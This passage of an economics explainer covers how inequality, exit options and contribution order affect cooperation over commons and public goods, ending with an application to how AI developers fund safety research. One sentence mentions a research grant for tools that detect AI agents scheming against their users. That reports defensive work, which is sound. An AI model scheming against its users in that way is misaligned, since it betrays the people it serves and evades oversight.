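In a group of *n* fishers, too, all will wait only if each owns at least *W*/*r*. The poorest can't own more than the average, *W*/*n*, so *r* must be at least *n*. Ten fishers could all wait only if the stock grew at least tenfold. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan admit that even the doubling needed for two fishers may seem "worrisomely high". They find that the requirement doesn't depend on the details of the fishing technology, although it can be weaker if a fisher's share of the later catch depends on having waited.

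In larger groups, the best outcome without rules is usually that some people wait and others don't. Suppose A and C own 140 each and B owns 20. B catches 20 fish in the first season and the remaining 80 grow to 240, so the total catch is 260. A gets 112 of the 240. If she fished early instead, she would compete only with B but get just 87.5, so she prefers to wait, and so does C.

With 120, 120 and 60, this no longer works. If A and C wait, 40 fish remain and grow to 120, and A gets 48, but by fishing early she would get two thirds of the original 100. According to the 1998 working paper, such partial conservation is an equilibrium whenever each fisher who waits owns at least *W*/*r*, each of the others owns less than *W*/*r*, and the others together own less than *F*. This example meets those conditions, but the proof sketched in the paper leaves out the case where a large fisher also fishes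 early and empties the bay.

When one fisher is rich enough to wait regardless of what the others do, a transfer from a poorer fisher to a richer one never increases early fishing. For example, if three fishers have wealth of 240, 40 and 20, the two poorer ones catch 60 fish early. Moving 10 from the poorest to the richest reduces the early catch to 50, while moving it to the middle fisher leaves the catch at 60.

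Without such a dominant fisher, concentrating wealth can still be harmful. If C, who owned 140 in the first example, gives 60 to A, then A owns 200, C owns 80 and B owns 20. C no longer has enough at stake to wait. B and C can now catch all 100 fish between them, so A has no reason to wait either, and the total catch falls from 260 to 100.

### Wells that run dry

Aggarwal and Narayan (2000), in *Does Inequality Lead to Greater Efficiency in the Use of Local Commons?*, also find that moderate inequality can be the worst, but for a different reason. In their model, two landowners decide how deep to drill their wells, then pump water from the same aquifer. The owner of a deeper well can pump until the water falls below the base of the other well, and then have the aquifer to herself. The owners differ only in what they pay to borrow money for drilling.

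Suppose a sole owner would keep 60 units of water in the aquifer, which is also the best amount for society, and two equal owners would keep 50. Each of the equal owners drills deeper than necessary, because otherwise the other could drive them out by drilling slightly deeper. Small differences in borrowing costs don't change how deep they drill or how much water remains.

Once borrowing becomes too expensive for the poorer owner, however, he is better off digging a shallower well and using it until it runs dry. The richer owner drills slightly deeper. If his well runs dry at 40, she pumps the water down to just below 40 and holds it there, since his pump would work again if the water rose. The stock is then lower than under equality. As his borrowing cost rises further, he digs a shallower well and she can hold the water at a higher level, until she keeps the stock at the best level of 60.

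Only very high inequality achieves the best outcome here, and equal owners fall short of it even if they trust each other. Aggarwal and Narayan also measure efficiency by the amount of water left. This overstates the harm from moderate inequality because it leaves out the savings from owners spending less on drilling than they would if they were equal.

Aggarwal and Narayan's results show that inefficiency is greatest when inequality is moderate. Baland and Platteau reverse this in their summary, writing that inefficiency is U-shaped, which would mean that moderate inequality is best.

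Baland and Platteau object that a spread in borrowing costs isn't the same as a spread in wealth. This matters here because the water level depends on the poorer owner's borrowing cost. If both owners were staying in and the poorer one loses wealth but his interest rate stays the same, the water level doesn't change. If the loss raises his rate, it can push him into the range where he gives up and the water level falls.

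Baland and Platteau had found that unequal access to credit reduces overuse of a commons, which might suggest that a government unable to control pumping directly should distribute credit unequally. Aggarwal and Narayan, responding to this finding, warn that moderate inequality could leave less water than equality, and that a very unequal distribution may be politically impossible.

### When the middle is best

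Bardhan and Ghatak found the opposite pattern, an inverted U, for a commons. In their model, inequality reduces overuse but wastes some of the land or other private input. In the two-season fishery, concentrating capacity causes no such waste, because a boat catches as many fish for a rich owner as for a poor one.

| Model | What is unequal | Outcome | As inequality rises, the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
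| Baland and Platteau | boats | catch in one season | stays level or rises |
| Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan | fishing capacity | catch over two seasons | falls, then rises, if equal fishers coordinate |
| Aggarwal and Narayan | borrowing costs | water left in the aquifer | stays level, drops, then rises above its starting level |
| Bardhan and Ghatak | a private input | efficiency | rises, then falls |

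Field evidence for any of these curves is limited. Bardhan and colleagues report that a study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found weak evidence of a U-shaped relationship between land inequality and cooperation, and that a study of 54 irrigation systems in central Mexico had similar results. Both studies are about farmers sharing water and maintaining channels, so even a clear U-shape wouldn't show that it arose for the same reasons as in the fishery.

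## What happens when some users can leave?

In the two-season model, a fisher who emptied the bay had no other income in the second season. Many users of a real commons can take their boats, herds or labour elsewhere. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan add this possibility to their model as an exit option, which is what a user can earn by leaving the shared resource.

As before, the bay holds *F* = 100 fish, uncaught fish multiply by *r* = 3, and A and B together own *W* = 300 units of fishing capacity. A fisher with wealth *w<sub>i</sub>* can now skip the second season and earn the equivalent of ψ(*w<sub>i</sub>*) fish elsewhere. If only one leaves, the other has the remaining fish to herself.

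Suppose A waits until the second season. B can wait too and take his share of the larger stock, or he can catch as much as possible now and then leave. He waits if

(*w<sub>B</sub>*/*W*) × *r* × *F* ≥ min(*w<sub>B</sub>*, *F*) + ψ(*w<sub>B</sub>*)

The left-hand side is his share of 300 fish, which equals his wealth with these numbers. The term min(*w<sub>B</sub>*, *F*) is the smaller of his capacity and the number of fish, since either can limit his first catch. Without an exit option, he waits if his wealth is at least 100. An exit option raises this threshold by whatever he could earn elsewhere.

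### When leaving pays everyone the same

Suppose any fisher who leaves earns 30, however many boats he owns. Each would now get 130 by leaving, so he needs at least that much to be willing to wait. If waiting would give A 180 and B 120, A would be willing to wait but B would not. A then has no reason to wait either, and they empty the bay together. Including outside income, A ends up with 90 and B with 70, much less than if both had waited.

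The exit option also widens the range of inequality in which the fishers are certain to empty the bay:

| Outside income | Wealth a fisher needs to wait if the other waits | Poorer fisher's wealth when the bay is certain to be emptied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67 to 100 |
| 30 | 130 | 64 to 130 |
| 60 | 160 | 53 to 150 |

In the last row, even equal fishers empty the bay, because each has 150 and needs 160.

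A flat income and an interest rate are both examples of a concave exit option, meaning one that rises less and less steeply with wealth. If a fisher could invest his capacity elsewhere and earn 20% of its value, he would need a capacity of 125 before he would wait. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan assume that someone with no wealth earns nothing by leaving, and that the exit option tempts fishers at some levels of wealth but not at others. If the option is also concave, fishers below a single critical level of wealth prefer to leave, and those above it are willing to wait.

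Their Proposition 7 follows from this. For any division in which both fishers own something, there is a more unequal one at which they can't both wait, and the poorer fisher gives up first. Proposition 9 covers the last row of the table. If average wealth is below the critical level, two owners can't both wait under any division, because at least one of them has the average or less.

According to Proposition 8, full conservation is still possible if one person owns everything, provided that conserving the fishery earns the owner more than emptying it and leaving. With an outside income of 60, a sole owner gets 300 by waiting and 160 by leaving. Olson's view that inequality helps therefore still holds in this extreme case.

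The poorer fisher's departure can benefit the richer one. Suppose A has 240, B has 60 and outside income is 30. B catches 60 fish in the first season, and the other 40 grow to 120. If B stayed for the second season, he would catch only 24 of them, so he leaves and earns 30. A then catches all 120, compared with 96 if B could not leave.

### When leaving pays mainly the rich

Now suppose that only someone with more than 180 units of capacity has a ship that can work in distant waters, where it would earn 150. If A has 190 and B has 110, B is willing to wait because he would get 110 instead of 100. But A would get 190 by waiting and 250 by leaving, so the larger owner is now the one who breaks the agreement.

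Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan analyse this kind of case with a convex exit option, whose value rises more and more steeply with wealth. They prove (Proposition 10) that if some division of wealth between two fishers allows both to wait, an equal division does too. In the proof, a fisher will wait only if his wealth falls within a single range, because a poorer fisher's share of the fish is too small and a richer one finds the outside income too attractive. Equal division keeps both fishers as far as possible from the ends of this range.

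The distant-water ship's earnings aren't convex in wealth, because they jump to 150 and then stay there. A would again be willing to wait if she had at least 250, but B would then have at most 50, too little for him to wait, so the conclusion still holds. For a convex example, suppose a fisher who leaves earns nothing on her first 150 units of wealth and 3 on each unit above that. She will wait only if she has between 100 and 175. Even a sole owner would then empty the bay and leave, so extreme inequality no longer guarantees conservation.

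A rich user is also harder to keep from leaving than a poor one. When outside income was 30 and B had 120, A could have given him 10 units of capacity. Both could then have waited, and she would have caught 170 fish instead of ending up with 90. They could also have shared the second-season catch differently. Each needed at least 130, or 260 in total, and there would have been 300 fish to divide.

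With the distant-water ship, A needs 250 fish to be willing to wait and B needs 100. Only 300 are available, so no way of sharing the catch makes both want to wait. A wouldn't give B 10 units of capacity either, because that would leave her with 180. If both fish early and she then leaves, she ends up with about 213 and B with only 37.

Letting one fisher confiscate the other's early catch could still work, but only if B, the poorer fisher, has this power. In the model without exit options, it helped only if the richer fisher had it. If B can confiscate A's early catch, A gets only 150 by leaving and prefers to wait for 190. If only A can confiscate, nothing stops her from emptying the bay and leaving. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan relate this to democracy, which may give poor users more power over rich ones. Whether that harms cooperation depends partly on what the rich can earn elsewhere.

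### When only one user can leave

A large trawler can move to another fishing ground, but the owner of a small boat might die at sea if he tried to follow. Suppose A can earn 30 elsewhere, whatever her wealth, and B can earn nothing. A now needs 130 to be willing to wait, while B needs 100.

If A and B start with 150 each, up to 50 can move from B to A before B stops waiting, but only 20 can move from A to B before A prefers to leave. A split of 190 and 110 is therefore safe if A has the larger share, but A prefers to leave if B has it, even though inequality is the same in both cases.

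If only A could earn 60 elsewhere, she would need wealth of 160 to wait until the second season. The fishers could not both wait with equal wealth, because each would have 150, but they could if A had 180 and B had 120. Moderate inequality in A's favour is therefore enough when only she has the outside income, whereas if both fishers had it, only a sole owner would leave all the fish until the second season.

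### Who leaves in practice?

Many field studies describe large users who moved on. In Mali and Mauritania, large herd owners, most of whom lived elsewhere, were much less interested than small herders in preventing overgrazing. In a Japanese fishery, industrial boats with large nets were more likely to deplete the stock than local fishers with hooks and lines. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan also cite a forest in Senegal where the local branch of the Mouride, a nationwide Muslim organisation, replaced light use by peasants and herders with intensive groundnut farming. Once groundnuts had exhausted the soil, the organisation could open up land elsewhere.

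Poor users have done the same. Another study from Senegal attributed overcutting to refugees from Guinea, who were more likely than other peasants to be landless and who made charcoal for the growing cities. Baland and Platteau saw both rich and poor users working illegally in a forest they visited in Uganda. Poor charcoal-makers moved from place to place and had no real ties to the villages, while rich businessmen from the capital sent workers and trucks to cut timber at night.

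These cases show that neither wealth nor poverty reliably makes people care about a shared resource. They don't test the propositions, because nobody measured what the users could have earned elsewhere at different levels of wealth. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan see the shape of the exit option as an empirical question. They suggest that it could be convex among poorer people, who can't borrow enough to start something else, and linear among richer ones, who can always earn a fixed rate of interest.

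Baland and Platteau point out that if work elsewhere is insecure, poor migrants have good reason to maintain their assets in their native village so that they can fall back on them.

### Outside jobs and Philippine irrigation

FAO's *Conditions for successful collective action* reports Robert Wade's conclusion from south India that cooperation was more likely to succeed when people needed the resource to survive. In *The Conditions of Collective Action for Local Commons Management*, Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi tested a related idea on 46 irrigators' associations in the Philippines, asking whether farmers cooperated less where more households made their living outside farming.

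A 1998 survey recorded whether each association managed to clean its canals, coordinate planting dates, take turns with water, and monitor compliance. The four answers were combined into a score with an average of zero. Non-farm households made up 34% of households in areas with less active associations and 16% in areas with more active ones.

The difference remained when Fujita and colleagues controlled for water supply, association size, population density, earlier experience with communal irrigation, and government support. Each additional percentage point of non-farm households was associated with a score about 0.018 lower, a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The effect is fairly small, since a difference of 18 percentage points corresponds to a score difference of about 0.3, compared with a gap of 2.9 between the average active and inactive association.

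The regression may leave out the places where outside work mattered most. It covers only 42 of the 46 associations. It excludes the other four, all of them inactive, because rapid urbanisation had made their household records unreliable.

The share of non-farm households is also an indirect measure of farmers' options. It suggests how much other work was available nearby, but not which farmers could get it, so we can't tell from the study whether richer or poorer farmers withdrew. A farmer can also cooperate less without leaving the land. Cleaning canals takes time, and Baland and Platteau note that people with better-paid work available give up more income when they contribute labour.

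### Outside income that pays for restraint

Baland and Platteau also give a reason why outside income might help. Restoring a damaged forest or fishery can require users to cut their harvest for a long time before they see any benefit. Where people can't easily borrow, those with another source of income are better able to do this.

Suppose A and B have 150 each, but each needs 20 fish to live on in the first season and has no savings or credit. They catch 40 fish, and the other 60 grow to 180, for a total catch of 220. If each could earn the equivalent of 20 fish from a first-season job and still fish in the second season, they could leave all 100 in the water and catch 300 later, so outside income worth 40 fish would raise the total catch by 80.

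This job gives no one a reason to empty the bay, because they can earn the income whether or not they stay in the fishery. The income adds the same amount to both sides of the condition for waiting, so it cancels out.

Baland and Platteau conclude that if people can borrow freely, outside opportunities harm cooperation when they make users' time more valuable elsewhere or reduce users' interest in the resource. If credit is scarce, the same opportunities can help, particularly if poor users have access to them and the resource needs time to recover. The fishery example suggests that the effect also depends on whether people have to leave to earn the outside income. If they do, and can already afford to wait, the opportunities should usually harm cooperation by tempting them to take what they can and go. If they can earn the income while staying, and would otherwise have to overuse the resource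 to get by, the opportunities should help cooperation by helping them cover their living costs.

In the Philippines, the contributions were mostly labour and the canals already existed, so outside income had more opportunity to do harm than good.

Damage to a resource increases both the need for help and the temptation to leave. If the bay held only 50 fish and a fisher could earn 30 by leaving, he would wait only if he had at least 160 units of capacity, instead of 130. Two equal fishers would wait if the bay held 100 fish, but with 50 they would catch what was left and leave.

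Outside agencies can pay users to hold back. Baland and Platteau say that village reforestation schemes at Arabari in India and Guesselbodi in Niger succeeded because they compensated poor users for income lost during the recovery. Users with good alternatives may need much more. In the fishery, a payment of 10 would be enough to keep B waiting when he has 120 and could earn 30 elsewhere. A would need 60 when she has 190 and could earn 150 elsewhere.

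Baland and Platteau find some support for this in northern India, where schemes to grow trees on farms did much better in districts with poor soil than in better-endowed ones. But farmers on poor soil also give up less by planting trees instead of crops, so the pattern may have more to do with how they could use their land than with whether they could earn a living elsewhere.

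## What changes when someone contributes first?

The neutrality proof assumes that A and B choose their gifts at the same time, but often one contributes first. A charity may announce a large donation before it asks anyone else for money, or a farmer may clear her stretch of a canal before her neighbours have decided whether to help. The first contributor can then influence how much the others give.

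Hal Varian showed in 1994 that when gifts are added together, giving in turn never raises provision and can lower it.

### Giving less on purpose

Suppose A and B have 60 each and A gives first. B sees her gift and makes his best response, which is (60 − *g<sub>A</sub>*)/2. For every unit she gives, he gives half a unit less, so provision is

*G* = *g<sub>A</sub>* + (60 − *g<sub>A</sub>*)/2 = (60 + *g<sub>A</sub>*)/2

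A maximizes the product of total provision and the 60 − *g<sub>A</sub>* she keeps, which she does by giving nothing. B then gives 30, and provision falls from 40 to 30. A's product rises from 1,600 to 1,800, while B's falls to 900.

When A and B give at the same time, A takes B's gift as fixed and stops when another unit of the public good is worth exactly what it costs her. If she gives first and B will cut his gift in response, another unit from her raises the total by less than one unit, so she stops sooner. When the public good and private consumption are both normal goods, B makes up only part of what she holds back, and the total is lower than when they give at the same time.

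On a commons, the person who goes first takes more. In the bay where each boat catches 12 − *E*, two fishers with plenty of boats send out four each if they choose at the same time. If A goes first, she sends six, and B does best by sending three. The total catch falls from 32 to 27, but A's payoff rises from 16 to 18. If A owns six boats and B only two, the order makes no difference, because B sends out both of his whatever A does.

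### A rich first contributor

If A is richer than B, she chooses her gift to maximise

(*w<sub>A</sub>* − *g<sub>A</sub>*) × (*w<sub>B</sub>* + *g<sub>A</sub>*)/2

Ignoring the division, the two brackets add up to 120, so their product is largest when each is 60. A therefore keeps 60 and gives the rest, B tops up her gift, and provision is 30, for a product of 1,800. She could instead give half her wealth and pay for the good alone, for a product of (*w<sub>A</sub>*/2)². This is higher than 1,800 once she owns more than about 85.

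| Wealth of A and B | A gives first | B then gives | Provision | Provision if they give together | A's product | B's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 50 and 70 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 1,750 | 1,225 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 80 and 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 84 and 36 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 42 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 86 and 34 | 43 | 0 | 43 | 43 | 1,849 | 1,462 |
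| 90 and 30 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |

Giving in turn does the most harm when A has somewhat more than two thirds of the wealth, but not so much that she would be the only contributor. It does no harm when wealth is very unequal in either direction. In the last row, B would give nothing even if he went first.

Transfers are still neutral while both players contribute, as Varian also showed, but the two no longer end up equally well off. As A's wealth rises from 60 to 84 and B's falls from 60 to 36, A's product stays twice B's.

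When A's wealth is around 85, greater inequality can help B, the poorer player. If B has 36 and gives 2 to A before she contributes, A pays for the good alone, and B's product rises from 900 to 1,462. When both contribute at the same time, B can never gain by giving money to A.

Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka (2018), in *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, study the same kind of model and put the switch at three quarters of total wealth, which is 90 here. At that point B would stop adding to A's gift even if A kept 60 for herself. But A already prefers to pay alone once she has about 85.

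A similar switch occurs in Olson's linear model. Suppose two owners have stakes of 60% and 40%, and the group's benefit is 20√*G* dollars. Alone, the larger owner would buy 36 units and the smaller would buy 16. If they choose at the same time, the larger owner pays for everything and gains $36. If she goes first and gives nothing, the smaller owner buys 16 units and the larger owner gains $48. When she goes first, she pays for the good only if her stake is above two thirds.

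Uncertainty about the other player can reduce the first gift further. Suppose the larger owner thinks there is a 75% chance that the other player will give nothing and a 25% chance that he cares enough to bring the total up to $64 whatever she gives. Her gift adds to the total only in the first case, so she gives about $20 instead of $36. If he then gives nothing, the total is only about $20.

### Can the first contributor commit?

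When A and B each have 60 and A moves first, A gives nothing and B then gives 30. But A still has 60, and her best response to B's gift is to give 15. If B expects her to give 15 later, he has less reason to give 30 now.

Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund point out in *Seeds to Succeed* (2009) that Varian's result assumes early donors can commit to giving only once. Without that assumption, the predicted total is the same as when everyone gives simultaneously.

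A player can commit to a small gift by spending the rest of her money. Itaya and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Kai Konrad on the strategic advantage of being poor, in which people spend more on themselves early so that richer people will have to provide the public good later. Varian gives the example of an older generation that spends its earnings instead of saving for retirement because it knows the younger generation won't let it starve.

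### Who wants to go first?

When each player has 60, a player's product is 1,800 if she goes first, 1,600 if both give at the same time and 900 if she goes second, so both want to go first. Itaya and colleagues let the players announce whether they will give early or late. If both announce early, they give at the same time and provision is 40.

When wealth is unequal, the poorer player either prefers to give early or is indifferent. The harmful order, in which the richer player goes first and holds back, is therefore never an equilibrium. For every division of the 120, provision is the same as when both players give at the same time.

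Varian reached a similar conclusion by supposing that the players bid for the right to go first. In the example with stakes of 60% and 40%, the larger owner gains $48 by going first and $36 by going second, so she would bid up to $12. The smaller owner gains $48 by going first and letting her pay, but only $16 by going second, so he would bid up to $32. He wins, gives nothing, and provision stays at 36. Varian advises anyone who can set the order to let the person who values the good least go first.

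In an experiment by Itaya and colleagues with 110 students in Japan, players didn't choose their timing as the theory predicts. In each of ten rounds, the computer paired students who hadn't met before and divided ten tokens between them at random. Each student then chose whether to lead or follow. The theory predicts that both will choose to lead when their endowments are similar. Both did so in about 20% of those cases, compared with 29% when endowments were further apart. Students with more tokens were generally more likely to choose to follow.

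Contributions fitted the model better. Pairs that gave one after the other contributed 3.31 tokens on average, compared with 3.47 for pairs that gave at the same time. The gap is in the predicted direction but small. The players chose the order themselves, so the two sets of pairs may have differed in other ways.

Nosenzo and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, gave players different stakes and tested two sets of rules for choosing the order of contributions. According to an earlier version of the paper, theory predicts a favourable order under one set of rules and a harmful order under the other. In the laboratory, players behaved much the same under both. They avoided the order in which someone with a high stake commits to a low contribution, and they tended to delay.

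### Subsidising each other

Varian also proposed a way to increase total contributions. Before anyone gives, each player names the share of the other's gifts that they will refund. If a 10% refund persuades the other player to give a dollar, it costs the player offering it 10 cents, rather than the dollar they would spend by contributing it themselves.

In equilibrium the two refund rates add up to 100%. The owner with 60% of the benefit refunds 60% of the other owner's gifts, and he refunds 40% of hers. Each dollar of provision then costs her 60 cents and him 40 cents, whoever gives it. Both want a provision of 100, which is the efficient amount. Their cost shares match Olson's rule of splitting each additional cost in proportion to the benefit.

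The larger owner's gain rises from $36 to $60, but the smaller owner's falls from $48 to $40 because he no longer gets the good for free. He can't avoid this loss by refusing to refund any of her gifts. Because she offers to refund 60% of his, he would want a provision of 100 even if she gave nothing beyond the refund, and buying it would cost him $40 after the refund.

With three or more players, everyone would rather leave the subsidising to someone else. Varian solves this by having the first player set the rate at which the second subsidises the third, and so on round the group. Someone has to enforce the promised subsidies, so the scheme doesn't suit players who can break their promises.

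### When one gift encourages another

Having A contribute first does harm in the original example because B gives less when A gives more. When contributions combine in other ways, B may not cut back. If the elasticity of substitution between contributions is 1, each gives a third of their wealth whatever the other does, so the order doesn't matter. With the weakest-link dyke, A builds to 30 and B matches her, which guarantees the highest equilibrium.

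Going first also helps with a project that needs a minimum amount. The two farmers' drain costs 10 and is worth 8 to each, but it may never be built if they choose at the same time. If A goes first and gives slightly more than 2, B can complete the drain for less than 8, so he does. A still pays much less than half, but both farmers get the drain.

James Andreoni argued in 1998 that this is why charities begin a campaign by announcing a large "seed" gift. Bracha and colleagues tested his model on 168 students in Pittsburgh, who played in pairs. Each unit contributed was worth 50 cents to each player. A player's first three units cost 40 cents each, the next four cost 70 cents each, and any more cost $1.10 each, so each player did best by giving three. In some sessions, the units were worth nothing unless the pair gave at least six in total. It was still an equilibrium for both players to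 give three, but it was also an equilibrium for both to give nothing.

The threshold didn't cause the expected failures, since pairs reached it more than 80% of the time whether or not the second player could see the first gift. When players gave without seeing each other's choices, the threshold raised average gifts by about 1.2 units, apparently because many gave extra to make sure of reaching it. Letting the second player see the first gift removed this uncertainty and reduced gifts to about 3.2 units each.

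Bracha and colleagues then ran sessions with 56 more students and a threshold of eight, which is too expensive for one player to cover alone as a precaution. A third of gifts were zero when players chose without seeing each other's gifts. Giving in turn made pairs much more likely to reach the threshold and raised their average earnings. The experiments support Andreoni's explanation only for projects with a high fixed cost.

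In a field experiment that Bracha and colleagues describe, List and Lucking-Reiley raised money for several $3,000 computers. They told potential donors that 10%, 33% or 67% of the cost was already covered. Contributions were about six times as high at 67% as at 10%. This fits the threshold model, but donors may also have taken a large early donation as a sign that the project was good.

### Giving as evidence

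In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) asks why people would follow someone who has a reason to mislead them. Suppose A and B work on a project and share what it earns equally. Each hour of work earns either 2 or 3, and only A knows which. Working *e* hours costs a person *e*²/2. If both knew what an hour earned, each would work 1 hour if it earned 2 and 1.5 hours if it earned 3.

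A wants B to think the project is good even when it isn't, because she gets half of what his extra work earns. So he has no reason to believe what she tells him. But if she works first, she can convince him by working 2 hours.

To see why, suppose the project is poor. Working 2 hours instead of 1 costs A an extra 1.5. It earns her 1 from her own extra hour and 0.5 from B's extra half hour, so she gains nothing by pretending the project is good. If the project is good, each hour earns more, so working 2 hours is worth it.

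When the project is good, joint surplus is then about 7.4, compared with 6.75 if B had known the truth from the start. To signal that the project is good, A works more than she would if B already knew. This brings her closer to the 3 hours that would be best for the pair, so the signal partly corrects free riding. In this project, each hour earns the same however long the other person works, so A can't get B to work more by working less herself.

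Lise Vesterlund applied the same idea to charities in 2003. Donors who can't judge a charity themselves may infer its quality from the size of an announced gift. In Andreoni's 2006 model, the first donor is tempted to exaggerate the charity's quality so that others will give, and only an unusually large gift is convincing. This favours a wealthy first donor, who can afford to make one.

The informed player may also choose to go first. In *After you* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2005), some donors don't know what the public good is worth. It can be an equilibrium for everyone to give at the same time, or for the informed donors to give before the uninformed ones. Itaya and colleagues report that donors in the accompanying experiment mostly chose to give in turn.

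Experiments have produced conflicting evidence about why people follow a first contributor. In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) found that a visible first gift raised contributions when only the first contributor knew the value of the good, but not when both players knew it. This suggests that the second player inferred the good's value from the gift. Meidinger and Villeval tested Hermalin's model in *Leadership in Teams* and concluded that a good example worked more through reciprocity, with people returning one generous act with another, than through information.

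### Do people put up with a first contributor who gives nothing?

Varian's result requires B to give 30 after watching A give nothing. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested whether people would do this. They had 192 students in Nottingham play 15 rounds, each with a new random partner. Every player had 17 tokens, but one member of each pair got about one and a half times as much from the public good as the other.

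| Order | Predicted total | Average total | High-stake player's predicted earnings | High-stake player's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 15 | 14.3 | 1,150 | 1,289 |
| Low stake first | 15 | 13.3 | 1,150 | 1,293 |
| High stake first | 6 | 10.2 | 1,340 | 1,203 |

As Varian predicted, provision was lowest when the high-stake player went first. But those players did not benefit. Second contributors often gave less than their own best response, which reduced their own earnings, and in about two thirds of these cases the first contributor had given two tokens or fewer. An earlier experiment by Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund had found similar punishment. The two players in that study had almost equal stakes, and the difference in provision between the two orders had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

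In other sessions, Gächter and colleagues made the stakes so unequal that, in theory, the high-stake player should make all the contributions regardless of who goes first. Total contributions hardly varied with the order, but both kinds of player earned more by going second. The high-stake player earned an average of 1,321 points when going second and 1,164 when going first.

When the high-stake player went first, she usually paid almost the whole cost and the other player gave close to nothing. Second contributors would punish a first contributor who gave too little, but they were much less willing to reward one who gave a lot. Fairness therefore protected second contributors from exploitation more than it protected the first.

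Players in these experiments had the same number of tokens, so everyone could tell how generous a first gift was. In a 2007 experiment, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden gave group members different endowments. A visible first gift still raised contributions, though by less than in groups with equal endowments, and it had almost no effect when players didn't know how the endowments were distributed. Those players couldn't tell whether a gift of ten tokens was generous or stingy, because they didn't know how many the giver had.

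## Which of these models fit AI safety?

Companies that build advanced AI have to decide how much to spend on AI safety, the measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may provide too little safety, because a company pays for its own safety measures while much of the benefit goes to others.

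They also match different parts of AI safety to different aggregation technologies. Common standards for testing AI systems need contributions from many developers. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as intended) would be a best shot because everyone could use it. Basic safeguards are closer to a weakest link, since unsafe development in one place can endanger people everywhere.

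No single model therefore predicts what happens as the gap widens between a leader (a developer ahead of its rivals in capability or resources) and a laggard (one that is behind). Published research is most like the gifts of A and B, safeguards against misuse are most like the island's dyke, and limiting the pace of development is most like limiting the catch in a fishery.

### How far apart are the developers?

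| In the models | For an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Endowment | the money, computing power and staff it can divide between products and safety |
| Stake | its share of the losses that safety work prevents |
| Capacity | the most computing power it can use to train and run models |
| Productivity | how much safety it gets for each dollar |
| Exit option | what it could earn from other businesses if it left AI |

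Google, Meta and Alibaba could fall back on advertising or online shopping, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. This difference matters for harm that stays within the industry, such as a loss of public trust, but not for a worldwide disaster, which no company could escape.

The gap in computing power is large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 16 times as many calculations as training DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, and that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as many. Epoch labels its GPT-5 and Grok 4 estimates speculative.

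The gap in capability is much smaller. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests, GPT-5 scores 150.0, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5. DeepSeek's model came out four to five months after the other two, so its developers could use newer methods.

DeepSeek's model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download, run and modify it. In May 2026, Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

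The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend in the skills needed for cyberattacks. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two findings are compatible because they cover different skills. Neither compares companies directly, and some lagging companies, such as xAI, have closed models.

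### Who pays for published research?

A published safety method is close to a pure public good, because one developer can use it without leaving less for the others. If each developer's findings add to a shared total, the model with A and B predicts that a wider wealth gap never reduces provision, as long as both have the same tastes, and that the leader pays for everything once the gap is wide enough. If only the best result counts, the leader also pays once the gap is wide enough, but two similar developers may each wait for the other to do the research. In either case, the leader doesn't need to pay for the laggard's research, since it can do the research itself.

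The available figures on joint funding partly fit this. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the industry body's fund for independent research has raised more than $10 million since October 2023 from donors including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic funders. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients that had received more than $5 million between them. They included several universities and Apollo Research, whose grant was for tools to detect AI agents that scheme against their users.

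A larger programme combines company and government money. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it and that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed.

All the companies named as donors are large American ones, which fits the model. But the Forum doesn't disclose how much each donor gave to its fund, so we can't tell whether the richest gave most. The grants also don't include the companies' own research, which probably costs much more.

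Paying outsiders can correct an inefficiency that Varian identifies. When the outcome depends on the sum of the players' efforts, the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if someone else could do it more cheaply. A leader with a lot at stake can avoid this by funding a university that does the same research for less.

Some joint work is a *club good* rather than a public good in the strict sense, meaning that many can use it at once but outsiders can't. The Forum also has a programme for sharing information about threats to AI systems and weaknesses in them, and it published a progress update on the programme in February 2026. If only members receive the information, it is a club good, and a laggard can free ride only if the members let it in.

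### Do richer developers have better safety practices?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates nine companies. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

Leaders did best overall, but xAI is a clear exception. It fell from fourth place to seventh, even though Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. In the model with A and B, a rich player gives little if they care enough about private consumption. The same may be true of developers. If so, giving more resources to the richest one wouldn't necessarily produce more safety.

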